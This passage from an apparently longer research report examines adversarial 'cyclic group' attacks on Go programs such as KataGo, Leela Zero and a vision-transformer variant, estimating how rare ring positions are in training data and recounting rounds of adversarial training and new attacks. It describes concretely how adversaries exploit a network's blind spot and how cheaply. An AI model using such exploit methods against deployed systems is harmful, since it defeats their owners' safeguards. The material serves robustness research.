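| 1 in 10,000 | 6,750 | 133 | 1,330 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 675 | 13 | 133 |

The ten rows from one game are also not independent, since they show nearly the same ring and share the same winner. Wu describes the outcome as a single noisy result for the whole game, which is why KataGo also learns to predict the final owner of each point. If a ring dies, the ownership target shows exactly which part of the board the network misjudged. If neither side notices that the ring could be captured, both targets record it as safe, and training reinforces the mistake.

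KataGo takes about a million training steps for every 250,000 new rows, so it uses each row four times on average before the row leaves the window. The 2019 run trained on batches of 256 rows. If an unsettled ring appeared once per 10,000 games, about one batch in 200 would contain a row with one. If it appeared once per 100,000 games, about one batch in 2,000 would. Training on all the other rows would reinforce a liberty count that ignores loops.

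The 67.5 million figure depends on kata1 having used the default settings, which it may not have. For the 19-day run, the default formula gives a final window of about 13.5 million rows, while Wu's paper gives about 22 million. Raising the exponent from 0.65 to 0.75 gives a closer match, about 23 million. If kata1 had kept a setting like that, its window in June 2022 would have held about 149 million rows, and every count in the table would be a little over twice as large. KataGo's training guide also describes a separate setting for how many rows the shuffling program keeps, so a training cycle may use only part of the window. The general picture stays the same, because the rate of rings is uncertain by a factor of 100 and the window size by a factor of only about two.

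The search also evaluates many positions that never become training rows. With 600 to 1,000 visits on a full-search turn, KataGo may search a line in which a ring closes and then play elsewhere. The network evaluates the ring position, but training never compares that evaluation with a real result.

### How someone could count them

A researcher could replace these estimates with a count using the scan described for human records and a sample from the 36 million kata1 games that predate the seeded ring positions. The steps would be:

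1. Keep only 19×19 games that begin from an empty board, and drop any with unusual starting positions.
2. Replay each game and run the ring test after every move, recording when each ring closes and whether it is already unconditionally alive.
3. Record whether the ring's stones are later captured.
4. Have a strong player judge a random sample of the remaining rings.

Step 3 is a useful shortcut because it needs no human judgement. A captured ring must have been in danger at some point, so the number of captured rings is a lower limit on the number of unsettled rings. The count would miss rings that both copies of KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe, and the attack on KataGo suggests there could be many of those.

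If unsettled rings appear in one of every 100,000 games, 2.5 million games would contain about 25 of them, enough for an estimate accurate to about 20%. Those games have around 500 million positions. If the ring test takes 10 microseconds per position, the scan would take less than an hour and a half on one processor core, plus the time to download and replay the games. Checking by hand would take longer, since one false alarm per 1,000 games would mean 2,500 false alarms to check.

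Full game records are better than training rows for measuring how often rings occur. KataGo records only a quarter of its turns as training rows, so a ring that is in doubt for five turns has about a 24% chance of leaving no row, and one in doubt for ten turns has about a 6% chance. Training rows are still the right thing to count when the question is what the network learned from.

Anyone counting rings in later data would first have to separate out the seeded games. One million games would include about 1,000 seeded games at a seeding rate of 0.1%, but only about 100 games with a natural unsettled ring at a rate of one in 10,000. The software version also matters. KataGo's *Various bugfixes for search and training* reports fixing an error that gave the komi the wrong sign in some games started from existing positions. Such an error wouldn't change which starting positions had rings, but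 it would change who was ahead and therefore how the players fought over the rings.

### Leela Zero

There seems to be no measured or estimated frequency for rings in Leela Zero's self-play. It is also less certain which of its games are still available. The README of LeelaMaster, a project that trained networks on a mixture of human and Leela Zero games, lists downloads of Leela Zero's training data and game records. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects, keeps a copy of that README, but the files themselves may no longer be available. Mixed collections like LeelaMaster's can't replace them, because they combine games by humans and several programs.

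There is better evidence that Leela Zero shares KataGo's weakness. Wu manually tested Leela Zero, Facebook's ELF OpenGo, and MiniGo, another independent copy of AlphaZero, on positions with large rings, and reported that all three misjudged the rings very badly. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero with the attack. These results suggest that Leela Zero had not learned to handle rings in training, as one would expect if rings were rare in its games, but they don't establish how rare rings were. A program could still misjudge rings that appeared fairly often in its games if nearly all of them lived, or if its design made the correct method hard to learn.

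Wu also expects some programs to fall into ring positions more easily than others because their playing styles differ. A rate measured for KataGo would therefore not apply to Leela Zero, even though both misjudge the same shapes.

If the game files are intact, Leela Zero would make a useful comparison. Wu notes that almost all major copies of AlphaZero for Go used one fixed board size and one set of rules. Leela Zero's games need no sorting by board size, which makes them closer to professional games. If rings were about as common in Leela Zero's games as in KataGo's 19×19 games, that would suggest KataGo's varied rules and komi make little difference. If rings were much more common in KataGo's games, that would point to those settings, or to some other difference between the two programs, as a cause.

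## What happened when cyclic positions were added to training

In December 2022, KataGo's public training run began starting a small share of its self-play games from positions that already contained a large ring. Most of the training continued as usual, and researchers measured how often the ring attack still worked, so the change can serve as an experiment on frequency. If KataGo misjudged rings only because it had trained on too few of them, adding more should have fixed the problem. The original attack soon stopped working, but new versions of it still won about half or more of their games against later networks.

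### Where the positions came from

Wu needed more examples than professional games contained. He explained in *Ars Technica article about go* that the adversary could supply them because it produced large numbers of semi-random ring positions. Wang and colleagues gave him their game records, and in mid-December 2022 he hand-picked positions in which the attack was already under way. A seeded game starts from one of these positions. KataGo plays both sides to the end, and the result goes into the training data like that of any other game.

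Wu also spent several hours adding contrasting examples, such as the same ring with more or fewer liberties, or with a different number of eyes that look false but count. A network trained only on doomed rings could do well by predicting that every ring dies. When two nearly identical positions have opposite results, the network must use the differences in liberties and eyes to predict both correctly.

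The sources disagree about how many games started this way. Wu put the share at roughly 0.08% when he added the positions, and wondered whether that was enough to have any effect. About two months later, he put it at a few tenths of a percent. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* describes a gradual rise from the first figure to the second, as online players found new kinds of ring and KataGo trained on them. *Early adversarial training*, a web page by the team behind the attack, gives about 0.1%. The rate in the first few months is therefore uncertain by a factor of about four.

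About 14% of KataGo's self-play games start from custom positions that ordinary self-play seldom reaches, which improves its handling of tricky openings and its analysis of human games. If 0.08% of all self-play games started from cyclic positions, they would make up only about one in 175 of these custom starts.

### The original attack stops working

The last network released before the change came out in December 2022 and lost all 50 test games against the original adversary at 200 visits per move. The June 2022 network had lost 97% of its games at 4,096 visits. Half a year of ordinary self-play training after June had produced no visible resistance to the adversary.

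By May 2023, after five months of seeded games, the adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits. The December test used 200 visits, so comparing the two results probably understates the improvement. Without any search, KataGo still lost 118 of 2,000 games, or 5.9%. It won all 400 games in a further test with more search.

Nobody trained a matching copy of KataGo without the cyclic positions, so the experiment has no strict control. Ordinary training is still an unlikely explanation for the improvement, because the adversary's win rate had shown no sign of falling before the change and fell steadily after it. Wang and colleagues also tracked three types of network that all learn from the same self-play games. The three improved at about the same rate per new row of data, as expected if the data caused the improvement.

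Few of the training games started from ring positions. The row counts in the names of the December 2022 and May 2023 networks differ by about 266 million, which is about 5.2 million games at the public run's average of 50.8 rows per game. About 4,200 of those games would have started from ring positions at a rate of 0.08%, or about 16,000 at 0.3%. The network had previously trained on tens of millions of games without learning to defend its rings.

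### New attacks on the seeded networks

Before these results were in, a contributor to the online forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo* asked whether training could fix such weaknesses in KataGo one by one until no obvious ones remained. The other possibility was that Go programs would be like image classifiers, which can be trained on one set of deceptive images and still be fooled by slightly different ones. The contributor thought the first outcome was possible because every attack so far had fallen into a clean category, such as early passing or cyclic groups.

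Wang and colleagues tested this by training their adversary further, this time against the seeded networks, for about 1,155 processor-days (days of work for a single high-end graphics processor). The adversary then won 188 of 400 games (47%) against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 at 100,000 visits. It still won by capturing a ring, but the ring was now in the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

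The extra training made the adversary more specialised, and its win rate against the unseeded June 2022 network fell from 97% to 56%. The team stopped training because of a conference deadline. They guessed from the trend that about 10,000 processor-days might raise the win rate against the May 2023 network above 90%.

Members of the same team later attacked two newer networks. The table gives the win rates of the successive adversaries, each playing with 600 visits.

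| KataGo network | Time with seeded rings | The adversary's usual ring | Win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate with more search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | Often in a corner | 97% | 72% at 10 million visits |
| May 2023 | 5 months | Middle of one side | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
| December 2023 | 1 year | Nearly the same inner shape every time | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | Larger and oblong | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |

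At each date in the last three rows, an adversary made a successful ring attack with a modest amount of computing, between 9% and 13% as much as the network it beat had used. The rising figures in those rows don't show that KataGo was getting worse, because the adversaries had different amounts of training and each faced a different network.

The adversary for the December 2023 network trained against a series of new KataGo releases over several months and settled on one inner shape, which contains two cuts. The researchers suspect that seeding had left fewer attacks that worked, so the adversary had to be more precise. But the next adversary needed only 293 processor-days of extra training, compared with 1,098 for its predecessor, and it found a larger, more open ring. It also won 35% of its games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, while the adversary trained specifically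 to beat that network won 27%. KataGo had therefore been weak against these larger rings for some time.

*Positional adversarial training*, another of the team's web pages, describes how Pelrine copied both attacks by hand. He needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits using the attack with the two cuts. With the larger ring, he beat it at 4,096 visits after only two failures. In that game, KataGo missed its last chance at move 232, when it could have forced a standoff between its ring and one of the surrounding groups.

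As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published win rates for a ring attack on a KataGo network released after May 2024. KataGo began releasing a larger type of network that month, but the researchers didn't attack it because they would have had to change their own version of the software. Go Magic's undated interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* lists circular groups among the things that Go programs still struggle with, but gives no measured rate.

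### How fast each correction took hold

In February 2024, Wu added positions to training from the adversary that had beaten the December 2023 network. By the May 2024 network, that adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. The same update also stopped an unrelated attack that did not use a cyclic group.

This correction was faster than the first one. After December 2022, KataGo trained for several hundred million steps before the original adversary's win rate dropped sharply. The second drop began soon after the new positions were added, and the May 2024 network came about 565 million steps after they were added. Judging by the row counts in the network names, those steps correspond to about 2.9 million new games. If 0.3% of those games started from rings, that would be about 8,800 games, only some of which would have used the new positions.

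The difference in speed has several possible explanations. The share of seeded games was probably higher in 2024 than at the start. The network had also trained on other rings for over a year, so it may have needed only a small adjustment. And since the second adversary built nearly the same shape every time, a small set of positions could cover most of what it did. The available results aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. If the last one is right, the quick correction is less impressive, because the network might have learned to handle one shape without learning much about rings in general.

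### What the seeding implies about natural frequency

Two months after cyclic positions were first added to training, KataGo's predictions for many of them were still improving with each new network. Wu inferred from this rapid learning that rings had been far rarer than a few tenths of a percent in ordinary self-play.

The argument can be written as an inequality. Let *s* be the share of games that start from a ring and *f* the share in which a ring forms naturally. Let *q* be how much a natural ring game teaches the network compared with a seeded one, so that *q* = 1 means that both teach it equally well. Before December 2022 the useful supply was *qf*, which was too little. Adding *s* was enough to produce rapid learning, so

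$$qf \ll s \quad\Rightarrow\quad f \ll \frac{s}{q}$$

The claim that the natural supply of cyclic positions was much less than what seeding later added depends on how badly KataGo did before the change. If it had been half as large, KataGo would probably have shown some resistance to the attack, but it lost all 50 games.

The seeding rate gives a limit on *f* only if *q* is known. The table shows the limit for three illustrative values.

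| How much a natural ring game teaches, compared with a seeded one | Limit on *f* if seeding was 0.08% | Limit on *f* if seeding was 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.08% | 0.3% |
| A tenth as much | 0.8% | 3% |
| A hundredth as much | 8% | 30% |

For rings in general, *q* is probably well below 1, because many natural rings are already safe when they close, so the network learns little from them. The contrasting examples lower *q* further, because natural games rarely include the same ring both with enough liberties and without. The seeded positions probably also cover more varied fights.

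Wu's inference therefore puts an upper limit on the number of useful examples in self-play, not on the number of rings. If one natural ring in 100 was dangerous enough to expose the error, rings of all kinds could have appeared in several percent of games without contradicting the experiment. For unsettled rings alone, *q* should be much closer to 1, so the limit is more informative.

The lower seeding figure makes the inference stronger. Wu's upper bound for natural games was 0.1%. If unsettled rings had occurred that often in self-play, and had been as useful as seeded ones, seeding at 0.08% would have less than doubled the supply, which seems unlikely to have turned 50 losses in 50 games into 50 wins in 50. At a natural rate of 0.01%, the same seeding would have increased the supply ninefold, and at 0.001%, 81-fold. The experiment therefore suggests that the natural rate of unsettled rings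 was well below Wu's upper bound, provided that seeded games were not many times more useful for training than natural ones.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers kept the share of ring games small to protect its strength in normal play. The researchers behind *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* were willing to sacrifice some strength, so they tried a much larger share. They started from the June 2022 network and the original adversary, and repeated two steps nine times:

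1. Train KataGo until its win rate against the current adversary levels off. KataGo plays 18% of its games against a frozen copy of that adversary and the other 82% against itself.
2. Train the adversary against the improved KataGo.

KataGo learned only from its own moves in the games against the adversary, so each of those games produced half as much data. About 10% of the new training data came from them, a share the researchers chose after trying others. When the share was 20% or more, KataGo often became noticeably weaker at ordinary Go, and at 5% or less it took longer to learn to beat the adversary. Playing whole games against an adversary uses more computing than starting from hand-picked positions, but nobody has to choose the positions.

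In the first round, KataGo's win rate at 300 visits levelled off after 16 million training steps. The official run had needed several hundred million steps for a comparable change, so the larger share of ring games seems to have greatly sped up learning. But the training window already held about 68 million rows of ordinary self-play. If the run added new rows at KataGo's usual pace, about 4 million would have arrived by then, including about 400,000 from games against the adversary. Those 400,000 rows would be only about 0.6% of the window. Like the official run, this estimate suggests that KataGo can learn to beat a fixed attack when rings make up only a fraction of a percent of the data.

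KataGo quickly learned to beat each adversary it trained against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, though it rarely reached 100%. Each new KataGo network also generally beat all the earlier adversaries, probably because the training window was large enough to keep the games from every previous round. In the discussion where Wu set out his inference, another participant had imagined that KataGo would learn to defend against rings in one corner, the adversary would move to another corner, and KataGo would forget the first defence while learning the second, in an endless cycle.

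The ninth adversary still won 59% of its games against the final KataGo network at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training it and all its predecessors took 26% as much computing as training that network.

The defence did make some attacks harder. The researchers trained two other adversaries against the final network without letting them face the intermediate versions. One won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and the other's win rate fell from 91% to 5%. Both attacks used rings. In one, KataGo's stones formed a long ring with gaps between sections that KataGo could normally keep connected. The adversary threatened to cut one of these connections, and when KataGo joined it, the move filled one of the ring's last liberties and let the adversary capture the whole ring.

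The final KataGo network was also somewhat weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, it lost 66% of its games to the network it had started from. Finding attacks took about 5,114 processor-days, compared with 282 for defending against them, which limited how many rounds the researchers could run.

These results are evidence that frequency alone doesn't determine whether KataGo learns to handle rings. About a tenth of the new training data came from games in which the opponent was steering towards a ring, roughly 100 times Wu's upper bound on the natural share of games with an unsettled ring. This training stopped the attacks KataGo had trained against, but it didn't produce a general defence.

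The experiment doesn't rule out rarity as a partial cause of the original weakness. A shortage of examples could cause a bad habit that similar examples added later fail to remove. The defensive training was also short. It lasted 256 million steps, about 2% of the final network's total, with the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the network) reduced to a tenth of KataGo's usual value. A network trained on many rings from the beginning might have turned out differently, but nobody has tried that.

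### Too many kinds of ring

One explanation for these results is that the training data contained many rings but few kinds of ring. Each round supplied games from a single adversary, which usually won in one way. The first adversary trained in the experiment kept a small living group inside the ring and led KataGo to give the ring an eye. The second built a very large inner group. The fourth to sixth used small inner groups that began at the edge of the adversary's own territory, and KataGo closed the ring when it invaded. The seventh and eighth used kos, and the ninth used a small diamond.

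Human players would defend against all of these attacks in much the same way, usually by capturing the group inside before the ring runs out of liberties. Someone who has learned to beat one version can almost certainly beat the others, but the KataGo networks had to learn each version largely from scratch.

Wu replied that the particular ring fight an adversary finds doesn't mean much. He thinks there are an enormous number of different ring fights, and that an adversary stops looking once it finds one that works. The ring may have a big eye, a small eye or none, and its eyes may or may not depend on the loop. Its stones may connect solidly or loosely. The group inside may be alive, dead or unsettled, and the ring may be racing an outside group, trying to make eyes, or both. Some liberties can be filled only by winning a ko, and others only after a preparatory move. There may also be a second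 ring inside the first.

There are three kinds of eye, two possibilities for whether the eyes depend on the loop, two kinds of connection, three states of the inner group and three kinds of fight, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 108 combinations. Ko liberties, liberties that need preparation and an inner ring can each be present or absent, which raises the total to 864. If the ring, the group inside it and the group outside can each have any of five liberty counts, the total is 108,000. These figures are only illustrative, because some combinations are impossible and others require the same move.

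At a seeding rate of 0.08%, KataGo would have played about 4,200 ring games by May 2023. If they had been spread evenly, they would have covered each of the 864 kinds about five times. They could have covered at most 4% of the 108,000, so a new adversary would have had plenty of kinds left to try.

KataGo plays most ordinary capturing races extremely well, although Wu accepts that they are just as varied as rings and says that many are hard even for professionals who have studied them for a lifetime. He thinks KataGo does worse with rings because self-play covers them far less well, and what the network learns from ordinary races doesn't carry over well enough. If he is right, rarity is still part of the cause, but the number of examples of each kind matters more than the total.

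That makes the natural rate look even less adequate. If one game in 10,000 contained an unsettled ring, the about 36 million public games before December 2022 would have included about 3,600 such games, or about four for each of the 864 kinds. The training window would have held only about 133 of them at a time, enough to cover at most one in six kinds. Even at Wu's upper bound of 0.1%, it would have held fewer than two games per kind.

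## How programs misjudge cyclic positions

If large rings are this rare in self-play, a network trained on it should misjudge positions that contain one and recover when the ring is broken. Researchers have tested this by editing positions, comparing activity inside the network, and trying the attack on programs trained separately from KataGo. These tests don't measure how often rings occur, so they provide only indirect evidence about frequency.

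### Counting liberties from neighbour to neighbour

The KataGo networks that lost to the adversary are convolutional. Each layer of a convolutional network combines the information at every point with that of the points directly around it. Information from further away travels one point per layer, which Wu compares to a game of telephone. KataGo's networks also share some averages taken over the whole board, but these don't show which liberties belong to which group.

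Wu hypothesises that the network learns to count liberties by passing running totals along connected stones. For example, a stone in the middle of a row might have one liberty of its own, to the north. If it receives a total of 3 from the east and 1 from the west, it adds its own liberty to each, passing 4 on to the west and 2 on to the east. The whole group has 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 liberties.

The same method works for any group that branches like a tree, because only one path connects any two of its stones and each liberty is added to each stone's total once. A ring has two paths between any two stones and no end where a total stops, so the totals keep circulating and add the same liberties again on every lap.

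Suppose a ring of *n* stones has *L* liberties spread evenly around it. After *t* layers, each stone has received totals covering *t* stones in each direction, so its count is roughly

$$\text{count} \approx L \times \frac{2t+1}{n}$$

The count is right when 2*t* + 1 equals *n*, at which point the totals from the two directions have covered every stone once. After that, it keeps growing with each layer, whereas in an open row it would stop at *L*.

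In one capturing race, a ring of 16 stones with 4 liberties faces a group with 6. Neither has an eye, and they share no liberties. The ring's owner needs six moves to capture and the opponent needs four, so the ring loses no matter who moves first. After 16 layers, the liberty totals reaching a ring stone with no liberty of its own have gone all the way round the ring in both directions, and each stands at 4. Adding them gives 8, which looks like a safe win against 6. The ring's owner appears able to ignore one of the opponent's moves and play elsewhere, which is what KataGo did in the games it lost.

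Doubling a ring's liberty count from *L* to 2*L* changes the result of a race only if the enemy group has more than *L* liberties but fewer than 2*L*. For a ring with 4 liberties, that means an enemy group with 5, 6 or 7. The ring wins on either count against a group with fewer liberties than its own, and loses on either count against a group with far more. The error would therefore go unnoticed in many natural races around a ring.

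The real miscount may not be an exact doubling. The network that Wang and colleagues attacked has 40 blocks of two layers each, so a total could go round a 16-stone ring five times in each direction and reach 40. Training could, however, have led the network to cap or shrink such totals. In the online discussion where Wu explained the idea, a researcher who had studied the internals of Leela Zero's policy network said that a group looking into a problem related to liberty counting "didn't get very far".

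To count correctly around a ring, the network would have to label each total with the stones it came from. Wu thinks this would use more of the network's capacity and be harder to learn, so it wouldn't be worthwhile while large rings are so rare. But a few layers are enough to cover a small loop, such as the stones around a one-point eye, and small loops occur so often that training corrects any mistakes.

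### Breaking the ring

Another participant in the discussion doubted that this fully explained the problem, because KataGo solves simpler problems in which a group's liberties lie inside it. Wu replied that this supports his view, since KataGo handles inner liberties correctly unless there is a large ring.

He had tested this by editing positions. In the original, a group surrounds enemy stones and links back to itself. In two edited versions, the enemy stones are still surrounded, but the group around them no longer forms a ring. A crosscut can break the ring without letting the inner group escape. In a crosscut, two black and two white stones occupy opposite corners of a small square, so neither pair connects.

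KataGo consistently misjudged positions of the original kind but judged the edited ones correctly. The result did not appear to depend on whether most of the liberties were outside the ring or shared with the group inside. Wu therefore had good reason to reject the explanations that KataGo mishandles surrounded groups in general or that it mishandles inner liberties. He published an illustration and a summary, but no set of test positions with error rates.

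Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison inside the network. They took a position with a ring, changed one stone to break it, and compared the network's activations, the numbers that each layer computes for every point, on the two positions. Each layer computes many sets of these numbers, called channels. The activations were fairly similar at layer 25 but differed strongly at layer 26, in only a few channels.

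The researchers then gave the ring position to a later KataGo network that had trained on games seeded with rings. Its activations differed from the older network's in much the same channels that had changed when they removed the ring from the board. This suggests that a fairly specific computation goes wrong, but it doesn't show that the channels hold liberty counts. Wang and colleagues present the result as a starting point for a fuller explanation.

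### Programs that trained separately from KataGo

If the fault lies in something KataGo shares with other programs, the same attack should work on them. Wang and colleagues ran their adversary, without further training, against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF (3.5%). The true rates could plausibly be roughly 3% to 12% for Leela Zero and 1% to 8% for ELF, so these results don't show that either program is more vulnerable.

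Both rates are low, but a player as weak as the adversary should have won nothing. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated *D* points below its opponent has a chance of winning of

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{D/400}}$$

A win rate of 6.1% corresponds to a gap of about 475 Elo points. The gap in general skill between a beginner-level player and a superhuman program is far larger. With a gap of 2,000 points, the weaker player would win about one game in 100,000.

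The adversary was also at a disadvantage in these games, because its search predicted its opponents' moves as if they were KataGo's. One of the researchers said in the discussion with Wu that modelling the other programs accurately would have taken a lot of extra software work and might not have helped.

A human player can adapt to an unfamiliar opponent. *Human games*, a page on the researchers' website, records the games Pelrine played by hand against several programs.

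| Opponent | Setting | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, a network newly trained for a tournament | 100,000 visits | Won the published game |
| Leela Zero | 100,000 visits | Won the published game |
| Leela Zero | 4,096 visits | Won 6 of 9 |
| JBXKata005, a KataGo-based program on the KGS server | Even games | Won 14 of 15 |
| JBXKata005 | Pelrine gave it nine extra stones at the start | Won the published game |

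According to *Human games*, JBXKata005 was the strongest program available to play on KGS at the time. In the one game Pelrine lost to it, he still captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. A top human player with nine extra stones would almost certainly beat any opponent. The single games at 100,000 visits show that the attack can work at that level, but they are too few to estimate a win rate.

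Pelrine won six of his nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, though that is a small sample. This suggests the adversary's 6.1% win rate understates how vulnerable Leela Zero is to a player who aims the attack at it. Others have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt. The last two are closed programs, so outsiders know little about their training games.

The adversary wins only if the program both forms a ring and misjudges it. Wu tested programs by hand on positions where the ring was already on the board, so the errors he found in Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo were errors of judgement. He concluded that the adversary has low win rates against other programs mostly because it trained only against KataGo.

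### A transformer trained on its own games

The open programs among these all use convolutional networks, and the closed ones probably do too. In early 2023, Wu did not know whether a transformer would do better, and he knew of nobody who had tried one in Go. In a transformer, every part of the board can use information from every other part within a single layer, so liberty counts don't have to pass from neighbour to neighbour.

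*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* reports training a version of KataGo that kept its inputs, outputs and training method but replaced the convolutional layers with a vision transformer, a design from image recognition. The transformer divides the board into patches of 2×2 points, which makes 100 patches for a 19×19 board with a border added. Training began with a 4-layer network, moved to 8 layers and finished with 16. Each larger network trained on the smaller ones' games before it played its own, so the transformer never learned from a convolutional network's games.

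The researchers estimated that the program played just below superhuman level at 32,768 visits and above that level at 65,536. It won two of three games against professionals and reached ninth place on KGS.

The original adversary, with no extra training, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. After 409 more processor-days of training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. That is a lot of training compared with the 563 processor-days spent on the transformer itself, so the result is weak evidence about how little computation someone would need to find such an attack from scratch. But the weakness did remain without the convolutional layers.

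*Vision transformer*, the researchers' page about this experiment, describes one of the games the transformer lost. The adversary staked out the centre at move 17 and had its inner group in place by move 49. The transformer closed a ring around that group at move 248 and captured the group at move 255, as a human normally would to save the ring. The adversary then played back into the empty space and formed a new inner group. By move 283 the ring was beyond saving, and the adversary captured it at move 335.

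Pelrine also beat the transformer at 65,536 visits. He built a loosely surrounded square group by move 56 and gave the groups enclosing the ring plenty of liberties, so that the transformer would have to detect the danger early. The transformer was in a lost position after move 208 and resigned at move 244. Pelrine found this attack easier than his attacks on the KataGo networks that had trained with seeded rings.

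For comparison, the researchers also trained an ordinary 10-block convolutional network with the same settings. The adversary that specialised in beating the transformer also beat this network, so its attack did not depend on features unique to transformers. At equal playing strength, the transformer was slightly less vulnerable to the original adversary than the convolutional network.

Both networks became vulnerable early in training, and more so as they grew stronger. Ordinary self-play may have reinforced a bad way of judging rings. Alternatively, stronger networks may play more like KataGo, making it easier for an adversary trained on KataGo to lead them into the adversary's usual ring. Win rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Someone would have to give the network the same ring positions at each stage of training and compare its predictions.

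*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* concludes that convolutional networks are not the cause of the weakness, and that the likely causes are self-play training or deep learning more generally. But the experiment shows only that a network can have the weakness without convolutional layers. Those layers could still contribute to it, and a transformer could also learn to count by passing totals along stones if that was the easiest method that worked on nearly all of its games. Wu attributed the weakness to both the type of network and a shortage of examples, and the experiment weakens the first part of that explanation more than the second.

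### Networks trained on human games

The networks described so far all learned from self-play. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, the networks that played on the full board learned from a million games between strong amateurs (7 to 9 dan) on Tygem, an online Go server. The paper compares a plain 10-block convolutional network with a 10-block hybrid in which three of the blocks are transformer blocks.

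They then tested both on rings, using 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues. The mean squared error was 2.58 for the plain network and 1.07 for the hybrid. Networks of this type normally rate a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), so the largest possible squared error is 4, and rating every position even would give an error of 1. The plain network's error is about what it would get by always giving the losing side an 80% chance of winning. The hybrid did slightly worse than it would have by rating every position even.

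The hybrid was clearly better, but mostly in that it was no longer confidently wrong. The study's measure of how likely the adversary's attack was to succeed fell from 70.44% to 23.91%. Changing the type of network can therefore reduce the error a good deal even when the training games stay the same. The full transformer, which trained on self-play, improved much less on its convolutional counterpart. But the two studies differ in their training games and tests, so their results are hard to compare.

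The plain network's result matters more for the question of frequency, because the network learned from human games and still badly misjudged rings. Self-play is therefore not necessary for the weakness, as one would expect if unsettled rings are also very rare in games between strong amateurs. But a test on 24 games that an adversary steered towards rings is limited evidence for that conclusion, because such positions differ from human play in other ways too.

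### Smaller boards

The original adversary needed a board of at least 12×12 to win with rings, but the minimum differed for some later adversaries. When the opponent used 512 visits, the last adversary from the nine rounds of attack and defence began to win with rings at 11×11, while one of the adversaries trained separately against the same final network needed 15×15. Some also won on 7×7 and 8×8, but these were ordinary-looking games that they won as Black, probably because the komi on those boards favoured Black.

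A failed attack on a small board doesn't prove that the program judges rings correctly there, because there may be too little room to build the ring and surround it. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* avoids this problem by constructing a ring position by hand on an 11×11 board and having the transformer evaluate it.

| Position on 11×11 | Visits | White's chance of winning, according to the transformer |
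|---|---|---|
| Ring intact (Black is winning) | 512 | 79.9% |
| One stone changed to break the ring (Black is still winning) | 512 | 1.7% |
| Ring intact | 2,048 | 6.5% |

The first two figures are averages over 10 trials. A single stone eliminated almost all of the error, as in Wu's edited positions, though this network had no convolutional layers. More search also corrected the error, presumably because on a small board the search could reach positions where it was clear whether the ring would survive.

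The transformer also lost often on 13×13 and misjudged the 11×11 position. This weakens the objection that 16 layers may be too few to analyse a ring that spans much of a 19×19 board. A ring covers fewer patches on a smaller board, so the transformer should have done better there if depth were the problem. The researchers leave open the possibility that a much deeper transformer would cope.

The number of training steps implies that the transformer learned from about 200 million rows, or roughly 3.9 million games if each gave as many rows as KataGo's games do. About 2.1% of the games in KataGo's recent training mix are on 11×11 boards, so if the transformer used the same mix, about 80,000 of its games were on 11×11. At a rate of one unsettled ring per 10,000 games, about eight of those would have had one. The actual number may be lower, since small boards probably produce fewer rings than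 large ones.

### What a shared weakness says about the training games

The programs that misjudge rings learned from different games. KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF, MiniGo and the transformer each learned from their own self-play, while the Tygem networks learned from human games. In nearly all of these games, two players of similar strength were trying to win, and neither was deliberately building a ring. The simplest explanation for the shared error is that such games rarely contain a ring whose survival is uncertain.

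The agreement between programs is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo all follow the AlphaZero method, and the transformer used KataGo's inputs and training code. If that method makes rings hard to learn for some reason other than scarcity, all of these programs would misjudge them. The networks trained on human games are more independent, but they were fully or partly convolutional.

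Even if programs misjudge cyclic positions because these positions are rare, we can't tell from the errors how rare they are. The table shows how many games with an unsettled ring each collection would contain at three assumed rates.

| Training games | Number of games | At 1 in 1,000 | At 1 in 10,000 | At 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo's public run before December 2022 | 36 million | 36,000 | 3,600 | 360 |
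| The transformer's self-play | About 3.9 million | 3,900 | 390 | 39 |
| Tygem games | 1 million | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |

Networks trained on each of the three collections misjudged rings. If a network needed 100,000 games with rings to learn to judge them well, all three collections would have had too few at every rate in the table, and the failures would not help in choosing between the rates. If a network needed only 1,000, KataGo's failure would favour the lowest rate. Nobody knows the real number, and it probably depends on the type of network and on how varied the rings are.

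KataGo kept losing to new ring attacks after its developers added ring positions to its training. So did the version that outside researchers trained through nine rounds against adversaries. Misjudging a ring therefore does not prove that rings were rare in a program's training games.

The Tygem collection would be good for measuring both how often rings appear and how badly networks misjudge them, because it is a fixed set of games. A researcher could scan it for rings, train one network on all the games and another on only those without rings, and compare their errors on the same test positions. If both networks did equally badly, the collection had too few rings for the first network to learn from, and the scan would show how many there were.

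## Other rare shapes that trouble Go programs

Players and researchers have found several weaknesses in Go programs besides their misjudgment of large rings. Some involve very common shapes, so they help test whether blind spots occur only in rare ones. As with rings, few frequencies have been measured, and most of the evidence comes from people who know the programs well.

### The gift attack

One adversary in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* never captures a ring. To encourage exploration, the researchers started its training from an early version of the original adversary that did not yet use rings. It learned to make KataGo's December 2023 network give away two stones for nothing. It won 91% of its games against that network at 512 visits, and its training used 6% as much computing as the network's. The adversary's win rate falls faster than those of the ring attacks as KataGo searches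 more.

The trick depends on a sequence that Go players call "sending two, returning one". Three points, A, B and C, lie in a row along the edge. White has a stone on B, and A and C are empty. Black holds the points above A and B, and White holds the other points around C.
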